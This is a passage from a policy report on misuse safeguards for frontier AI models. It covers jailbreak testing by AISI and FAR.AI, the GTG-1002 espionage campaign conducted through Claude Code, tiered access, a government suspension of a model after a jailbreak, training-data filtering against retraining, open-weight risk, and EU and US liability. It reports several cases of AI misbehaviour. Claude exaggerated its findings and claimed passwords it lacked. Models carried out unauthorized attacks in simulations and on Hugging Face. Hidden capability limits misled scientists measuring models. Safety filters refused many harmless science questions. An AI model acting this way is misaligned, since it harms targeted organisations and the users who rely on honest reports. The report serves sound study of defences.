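Other testers have jailbroken the models that did well. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI developed one for hacking requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A blog post by the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 up to its launch.

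These results are compatible because FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, while AISI's specialists had more inside information about GPT-5.6 than an ordinary customer would. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence of what an attacker can do with ready-made techniques, and AISI's record is better evidence of what a determined expert can do.

AISI's tests also show that safeguards have improved. It tested whether two leading systems, released six months apart, would help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat the second's using a new technique. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

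The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. The gap exists partly because companies have built extra monitoring specifically for biology. AISI adds that a company can defend a field more easily if the dangerous requests have few innocent uses. This reflects Narayanan and Kapoor's point that refusing everyone also blocks people with innocent requests.

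More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack in an AISI competition, where capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much money and work each company had put into its defences. That is fairly good news for regulators, since companies with weak defences can copy better ones. Timm and colleagues make the same point about the weaknesses they found in Grok and Gemini, for which other companies had already described and deployed suitable defences.

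As long as some models are poorly protected, a strong safeguard on another model won't stop a criminal who can use them equally well for the same task. The safeguard matters much more when only the best-protected model can do the task, but that advantage is temporary because developing a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. AISI therefore describes the benefit as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers can't yet use it.

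### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the best-known case of account monitoring, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, in September 2025. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002 and concludes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making a few important decisions.

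Claude's refusal training did not stop the group, which pretended to be doing legitimate security work. Monitoring caught the group, but late. Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, Claude had extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value.

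The harm the bans prevented is hard to estimate, because nobody knows how many of the other targets would have been breached. Claude's mistakes also limited the harm, since it exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have working passwords when it had none. Anthropic is the main source for this account, and outside researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details needed to check it.

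Clymer and colleagues' safety case would not have covered GTG-1002, because GTG-1002 was neither a novice nor short of money. The one-month rule would not have helped either, because a spy needs to copy a database only once and can do so in less than a month.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

By 2026, the leading companies had begun to give different customers different versions of a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview for trusted organisations, but this gave them only a short head start. By mid-May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) had reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at finding security vulnerabilities. AISI had defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

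Anthropic's next release, on 9 June, was two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Claude Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Only a small number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work such as finding software flaws before criminals do. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic updated the public version to Fable 5.1 in September.

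OpenAI has restricted what most users can do with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for hacking ability. The public version, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and according to Axios only a small group of testers could use the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

Shevlane imagined this kind of tiered access in 2022. It partly answers the objection that a model can't tell a defender from an attacker, because the company decides in advance which customers to trust. But it only deals with what customers ask for, so it doesn't protect against attacks that a model carries out without authorization. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

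### Why did Anthropic suspend Fable 5?

Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its launch. Two documents that Anthropic published at the time explain why, although they give only the company's side. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent the company an export control order at 5.21 pm on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees.

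The government's order depended on checking users' nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to do this in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, whom the government had not ordered it to stop serving.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws.

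In its defence, the company said the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible, and it is a good argument if the tests are right.

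Anthropic says it sets Fable 5's filters to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, so they also block many that are probably innocent. It calls this a "safety margin". If a jailbreak moves the boundary slightly, the additional requests that get through are still mostly innocent. Anthropic places Amazon's technique in this margin, well short of the dangerous abilities for which it restricts Mythos 5.

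Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks and trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

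If so, the government had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users because of a narrow weakness in unusually good safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, and AISI's results make that plausible. But the government may have had concerns that it didn't share, and officials who learn of a weakness in a powerful model's safeguards can't always wait two weeks for tests to show how serious it is.

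The companies had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure.

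### Refused customers

Customers had called the old safeguards too broad, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of the scale. When Fable 5 refuses a question, Anthropic can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a standard test of graduate-level science, with this fallback and 55.56% without it, when every refusal counted as a wrong answer. Safeguards had therefore diverted more than a third of the questions.

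Across all the tester's tasks, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. So the burden falls on a minority of users, and heavily on scientists, who are among those with the most to gain from a capable model. Given these scores, passing refused questions to an older model is a sensible compromise, but it gives customers a weaker model for the hardest work. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for those the safeguards sent to Opus 4.8.

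Filters can also block researchers who defend against attacks. As calculated earlier, even an accurate filter blocks many innocent people when few requests are malicious. A trusted-user programme can prevent this for the users it admits, but small hospitals and independent researchers may find it harder to join than large technology companies do.

### Private gatekeepers

Whoever runs these controls has a good deal of power. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" within a day of the model's launch. Customers can look elsewhere when a model visibly refuses, but a hidden limit lets them believe they have seen its best work, which could mislead scientists who are measuring what it can do. Anthropic quickly reversed the policy because of complaints, but people can only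 complain about limits they discover.

Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replies that publishing a model doesn't distribute that power, because each user becomes free to do what they like with the technology but nobody gains a say in how others use it. He also doubts that publication would benefit the weak most. He suggests that if handcuffs were on sale everywhere, the police would still be the ones making arrests, and that an employee with AI surveillance software can't use it on the boss. He would have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

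This is a persuasive case for society having rules, but a weaker defence of companies that write their own. Government control is not automatically fairer, however. In the Fable 5 episode, an unexplained order took effect within hours and treated people differently by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans and easier to issue. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

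### Stolen accounts and stolen weights

Trusted-user programmes make some accounts much more valuable to a thief. An ordinary customer's stolen password gives the thief a model with full safeguards, but a password stolen from one of Anthropic's security partners could give him Mythos 5. His requests might not look odd, since the partner also routinely looks for flaws in software. Companies can reduce this danger by tying an account to particular machines and limiting each partner to the systems it is supposed to defend, though these restrictions make the model less convenient for the partner to use.

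Someone may not need to steal a model if they can reproduce it. Shevlane notes that people can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and suggests limiting how many questions each customer may ask. A published description might be enough to reproduce a specialised tool. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this means for controls on access to the originals.

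Theft of the weights would be worse than either, because the company could no longer check identities, filter answers, watch accounts or ban anyone using the stolen copy. Only the refusal training would be left, and AISI reports that people who hold a model's weights can remove that cheaply. The thief would then be in the same position as anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights.

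## What remains when anyone can download and alter the model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer has no more control over those copies than if the weights had been stolen, and can't repair or recall them if testers find a serious weakness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues list this loss of control among the features that set open-weight models apart in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They add that limits on who may download the weights are hard to enforce, as Meta discovered in 2023 with its first LLaMA model.

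Some oversight is still possible when people rent computers to run the model. Companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they are running and could look for misuse on the developer's behalf. But this oversight doesn't cover people who have enough hardware to run the model themselves.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so users download it with the model. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers showed that further training can remove a model's refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. Some recent open-weight models rarely refuse even before anyone alters them. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with hacking tasks without refusing.

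A company that sells access to a model with a dangerous ability can rely on filters and bans to control its use, but a developer that publishes the weights has to decide whether the model should have the ability at all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours measures that developers take before the weights exist, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned.

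### Safeguards that survive retraining

Researchers first tried to add lasting safeguards to finished models. In tamper-resistant training, for example, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining and teaches the model to withstand it. In tests by other researchers, retraining still defeated the best-known version, which also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Other methods did little better, usually failing within a few hundred updates to the model's weights. A likely reason is that late training mostly hides what a model knows without removing it.

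O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

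The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on the one of the two biology tests that hid the alternative answers. The questions covered knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, so that the researchers could publish their work safely.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They also withstood ordinary retraining on unrelated text, which quickly undid a leading alternative called circuit breaking. This helps protect against careless deployers, since a firm adapting a model to its own business could otherwise remove the safeguard without knowing.

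Filtering fails if someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

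The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. This is true of a single fact, but a model that reads and combines papers could still help considerably, because beginners in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did much better with AI than with the internet alone.

Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, probably because insults require no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. By that reasoning, it should work better for biological weapons than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

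### Is 10,000 steps a lot?

The computing time for retraining is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien and colleagues' retraining runs would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good training data. The dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, and a dataset of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

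That hope is weaker for specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, without viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good at other tasks. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost abilities for $80 or less, even in the largest model. The sequences came from a standard scientific database, so nobody had to spend $200,000 to collect them.

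The filter's effect was also uneven. Most of the damage was to the model's understanding of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference for some other virus families. A developer who reported only the average effect could give a misleading impression.

Other researchers are trying to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text. They argue that a developer could later train a separate version of the model on the removed text, such as one for vetted scientists, at reasonable cost, but that this would be quite expensive for an outsider.

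In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the documents that a filter discards, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the discarded medical text. With filtering alone, their model of about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The extra steps raised this to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from three times at the smallest size they tried.

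Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's training data. The figure for filtering alone is far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million partly because the two teams measured different things, and predicting the style of medical papers is easier to relearn than the answers to hard questions. On medical questions, the method's advantage over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack. The method also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

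These safeguards help against people with little skill or patience, and they last longer than refusals. None of the experiments shows that they would stop a competent group with the right data. They also depend on the developer choosing to use them. A company that doesn't care about misuse can skip the filtering, and once it publishes the weights, nobody else can add filtering to every copy.

### Marginal risk in six steps

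An open-weight model can be open to misuse and still make the world little more dangerous, if criminals already have tools that are just as good. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Narayanan, propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a release:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm would happen without open-weight models.
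3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A review of seven studies on different kinds of misuse found that six were incomplete. A study of biological risk, for example, showed that an open-weight model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that the model increased the risk.

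Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to hackers, from individuals to governments, who use AI to search software for security flaws. Hackers had automated search tools long before language models, and software companies used the same tools to find and repair flaws first. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open-weight models to find flaws. Keeping a model closed might not have helped much, since its owner would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a defender's. New models could also strengthen defences. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders kept their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence did not change dramatically.

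By 2026, the earlier evidence of low marginal risk no longer applied to open-weight models as capable as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it noticed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A group like the one behind that campaign might now be able to run much of a similar one on its own computers, where no company could detect the campaign or ban the group's accounts. The simulation had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a real company.

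The same steps can apply to a biological threat, such as a small group without specialist training that wants to produce a known virus. Without AI, the group can still use the internet, but it has to get materials and do difficult laboratory work. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information. The later laboratory trial with novices also found no clear benefit on the core tasks, though it was too small to rule one out.

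The comparison with the internet becomes less reassuring as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at solving problems in laboratory experiments. A web page can describe a procedure but can't work out why somebody's attempt at it failed. Defences such as vaccines also take much longer to make and distribute than software updates. The evidence still suggests that AI adds little for complete novices, but there is less evidence that this holds for people who have laboratory skills and lack specialist knowledge. A biological attack could do so much damage that even a small increase in its probability could matter more than a large increase in phishing.

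Kapoor and colleagues admit that the framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't deal with threats that nobody has thought of. The baseline it uses can also shift. Suppose each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total risk would have risen by about 63%. This matters particularly for open weights because each release stays available, and the next developer can cite it to justify its own. A regulator should therefore also compare the current risk with the risk at a fixed earlier date.

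### A head start of a few months

Many estimates of marginal risk depend on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. Hacking ability has its own estimates:

| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months |
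| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap in hacking is growing again. Within AISI's range, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven on the simulated network attack, for which AISI had fewer tests.

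Open-weight models can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but was also far behind the leading American models at hacking. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden improvement it saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

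During this adaptation buffer, software companies can use the closed model to search their products for flaws, then fix the flaws and send out updates. Their customers can install the updates, replace equipment that no longer receives them, and limit what an intruder could reach from a single machine. Trusted-user programmes such as Project Glasswing are most valuable in these months, provided they admit the organisations with the most to repair.

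A lag of four to seven months is probably long enough for a large software company to fix many of its own flaws, but not for every hospital to replace its old machines. AISI's figure applies only to hacking. The same lag may be far too short for biology, because few governments could design a new screening system, pass a law and inspect suppliers in half a year. But defenders can start before a dangerous model exists, so that they only have to make the final adjustments during the lag.

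### The case for openness

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects to the idea that closed models are the safe option. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he compares AI models to computers. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse of a general-purpose model would be to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service instead. The company behind the service would still have the full model.

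Howard thinks this difference in power would be dangerous if AI became as capable as its developers expect. Governments and rich companies would train their own models, and others would steal one or bribe someone to get it. Enforcing the restrictions might require surveillance of everyone's computers. He wants the law to regulate what people do with AI and to require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive equipment. He argues that most people would use powerful models to create things and protect each other.

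Openness also has practical benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study such a model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later, when a commercial service would have retired the model. Downloaded copies can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects honest users. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost a tool overnight, which couldn't have happened to anyone running a downloaded model.

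The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face has already used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

### The case against

Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls that claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Giving both the same model helps the gang first, even if there are far more hospitals than gangs.

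Howard's comparison with computers is a good argument against promising that a model can never do harm, but it is a less convincing one for publishing every model, because a capable model might supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks and an ordinary computer doesn't provide. Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until people use them, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

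His worry about concentrated power is more serious, and fits the warnings about AI-enabled coups, but publishing weights only partly addresses it. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models are unlikely to make the supply of computing power less concentrated. People who download a model can alter it, but most could not train its successor, and the company that could may keep the successor closed.

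The strongest reason for caution is that a developer can publish a closed model later, after defenders have prepared, but can never withdraw an open one. This supports waiting when a model has a new and dangerous ability. It gives little reason to withhold models that add nothing to what is already available, which probably include most of the models developers publish.

### Who do downstream defences protect?

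Both sides want better defences at the point where harm occurs, since these work whichever model an attacker used. An email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote it. However, each defence protects only the places that have it:

| Harm | Defence | Where it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Filters in email services and operating systems | Most ordinary email | Convincing messages and other channels |
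| Hacking | Software updates and layered security | Organisations that keep both up to date | Old equipment and slow owners |
| Fake intimate images | Shared lists of images to take down | Platforms that take part | Small, anonymous or encrypted services |
| Biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers that screen | Other suppliers, and groups that make their own DNA |

Howard argues for this approach with an example from biology. If a desktop DNA printer could help someone make a dangerous virus, he writes, securing them all would be a big job, but far smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He is right that it would be a smaller job. The proposals for provably safe synthesisers would go further than current practice, in which suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying.

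Screening of gene-synthesis orders is incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but this did not cover customers using other funds. The White House ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025.

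Screening software also makes mistakes. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing software often failed to recognise them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

Taking these figures as a rough illustration, suppose that 80% of orders go to suppliers that screen and that screening catches 97% of dangerous ones. If attackers chose suppliers at random, the share of dangerous orders that got through would be

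**1 − (0.80 × 0.97) = 0.224, or about 22%.**

Perfect software at the suppliers that already screen would reduce this only to 20%, while extending the existing software to every supplier would reduce it to 3%. The difference is larger if attackers don't choose suppliers at random, because they can look for one that doesn't screen and so avoid even perfect software elsewhere. Universal screening would protect people from users of both open and closed models, but the law would have to require it of suppliers that have so far chosen not to screen.

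## Who does the law hold answerable for harm: developer, deployer or user?

Whether a law requires precautions or makes somebody pay after harm occurs, legislators and judges have to decide who bears the duty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that this would be easy if safety were a feature of the model, because a company would be liable only when its safety guarantee failed. Since they think it isn't, they call the question of responsibility "extremely messy". They believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from the good ones, but they see no legal tool to make developers pay.

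They suggest, as a first step, requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. This follows the "least cost avoider" principle, which places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties among several parties, including companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there. The "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. This is often the developer, but it can also be a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model.

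### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act combines the design and deployment views through two definitions. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The Act takes that intention from the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

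*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes a definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

Under the first definition, courts don't have to work out what a designer privately wanted. They hold the designer to the published purpose, including any boasts in advertisements. The intended purpose also includes the setting, so if the makers of the DNA tool write that it is only for closed laboratories with trained reviewers, those laboratories are part of that purpose.

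The second definition requires the provider to consider uses it did not intend. "Misuse" here covers honest mistakes, like that of the firm that took the DNA tool outdoors, as well as use for a harmful end. The definition's reference to other AI systems could also cover the combinations of safe models that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested.

Under Article 9, which uses these definitions, the provider of a "high-risk" system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, and must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use. But this duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

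A system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education, employment or critical infrastructure. The DNA tool and a program that writes emails probably meet neither test, so Article 9 doesn't cover some of the misuse that people worry about most.

A provider might try to avoid these duties by declaring that its system is not for high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would still count as high-risk unless the provider excluded such uses consistently in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

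### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing the system's known limitations and giving access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk.

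The basic rule is sensible, because whoever moves a system into a new setting knows most about that setting. The exception is more troubling, because one sentence from the original provider can leave the new provider responsible for a system it has no right to examine closely. Makers of general-purpose models must still give some basic information to the firms that build on them.

### Separate duties for the largest models

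The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft.

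A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. The code lists four risks that every such provider must examine: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Providers are expected to involve independent outside evaluators, who have a more formal role here than in the recent voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model's release.

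These duties fall on the developer, but they cover more than the model's design. The code's measures range from filtering training data to access controls and staged release. Gardhouse and colleagues consider access controls more promising than content filters against the misuse of agents, because filters work best on a single harmful request, while an agent may do harm through a long series of innocent-looking steps. But they add that once a customer has access, these controls don't let the developer influence how the customer builds the model into an agent.

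### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates. Other rules kept their dates, including the transparency duties covered in COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

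| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including the duties in Articles 9 and 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

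Until December 2027, the Act's main duties to prevent misuse fall on the developers of the most capable models. The firms that adapt those models, and know where they will run, have longer to prepare.

### Do deployers have to prevent misuse?

Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act deals with misuse at the deployment stage "only indirectly". The main relevant duty of a high-risk system's deployer is to take appropriate measures to use it according to its instructions. The Act also bans certain manipulative uses and sets transparency rules for deepfakes and for systems that claim to recognise emotions. None of these rules requires a deployer to anticipate new kinds of malicious use, such as a stranger hijacking its AI agent.

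When discussing unreliable agents, they say that deployers are perhaps best able to control an agent in use, because deployers choose its tools, permissions and environment. When discussing misuse, they say that model providers have far greater leverage. Both can be true, since the developer decides who gets a capability and the deployer decides what an agent with that capability can reach.

The criticism is strongest when the wrongdoer is somebody other than the deployer. A company that gives an agent access to its customers' bank details is well placed to stop a thief from misusing that access, so it makes sense for the law to require this. That duty would do much less to stop a malicious deployer, who would ignore it as readily as he ignores the instructions, so criminal law has to deal with him.

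### Software as a defective product

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets out who is liable after someone suffers harm from a defective product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for resulting harm.

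An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, damage to their property or loss of their data, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, its instructions, its ability to keep learning and how other products may affect it. A manufacturer that controls a product's software updates can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

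A system could be formally guaranteed to meet its specification and still be legally defective, because the court compares it with what the public may expect, not with what the designer wrote. The careless designer of the DNA tool could prove that it follows the list of forbidden sequences and still lose a case over a dangerous sequence that should have been on the list.

It is hard for an outsider to prove that an AI system is defective, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that ignored foreseeable misuse might therefore find it harder to defend itself.

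Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. But the product must have been defective, and a criminal's success in misusing it doesn't prove that it was.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

In the United States, most claims about harm of this kind depend on state law. To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. A famous test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

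**B < P × L,**

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss.

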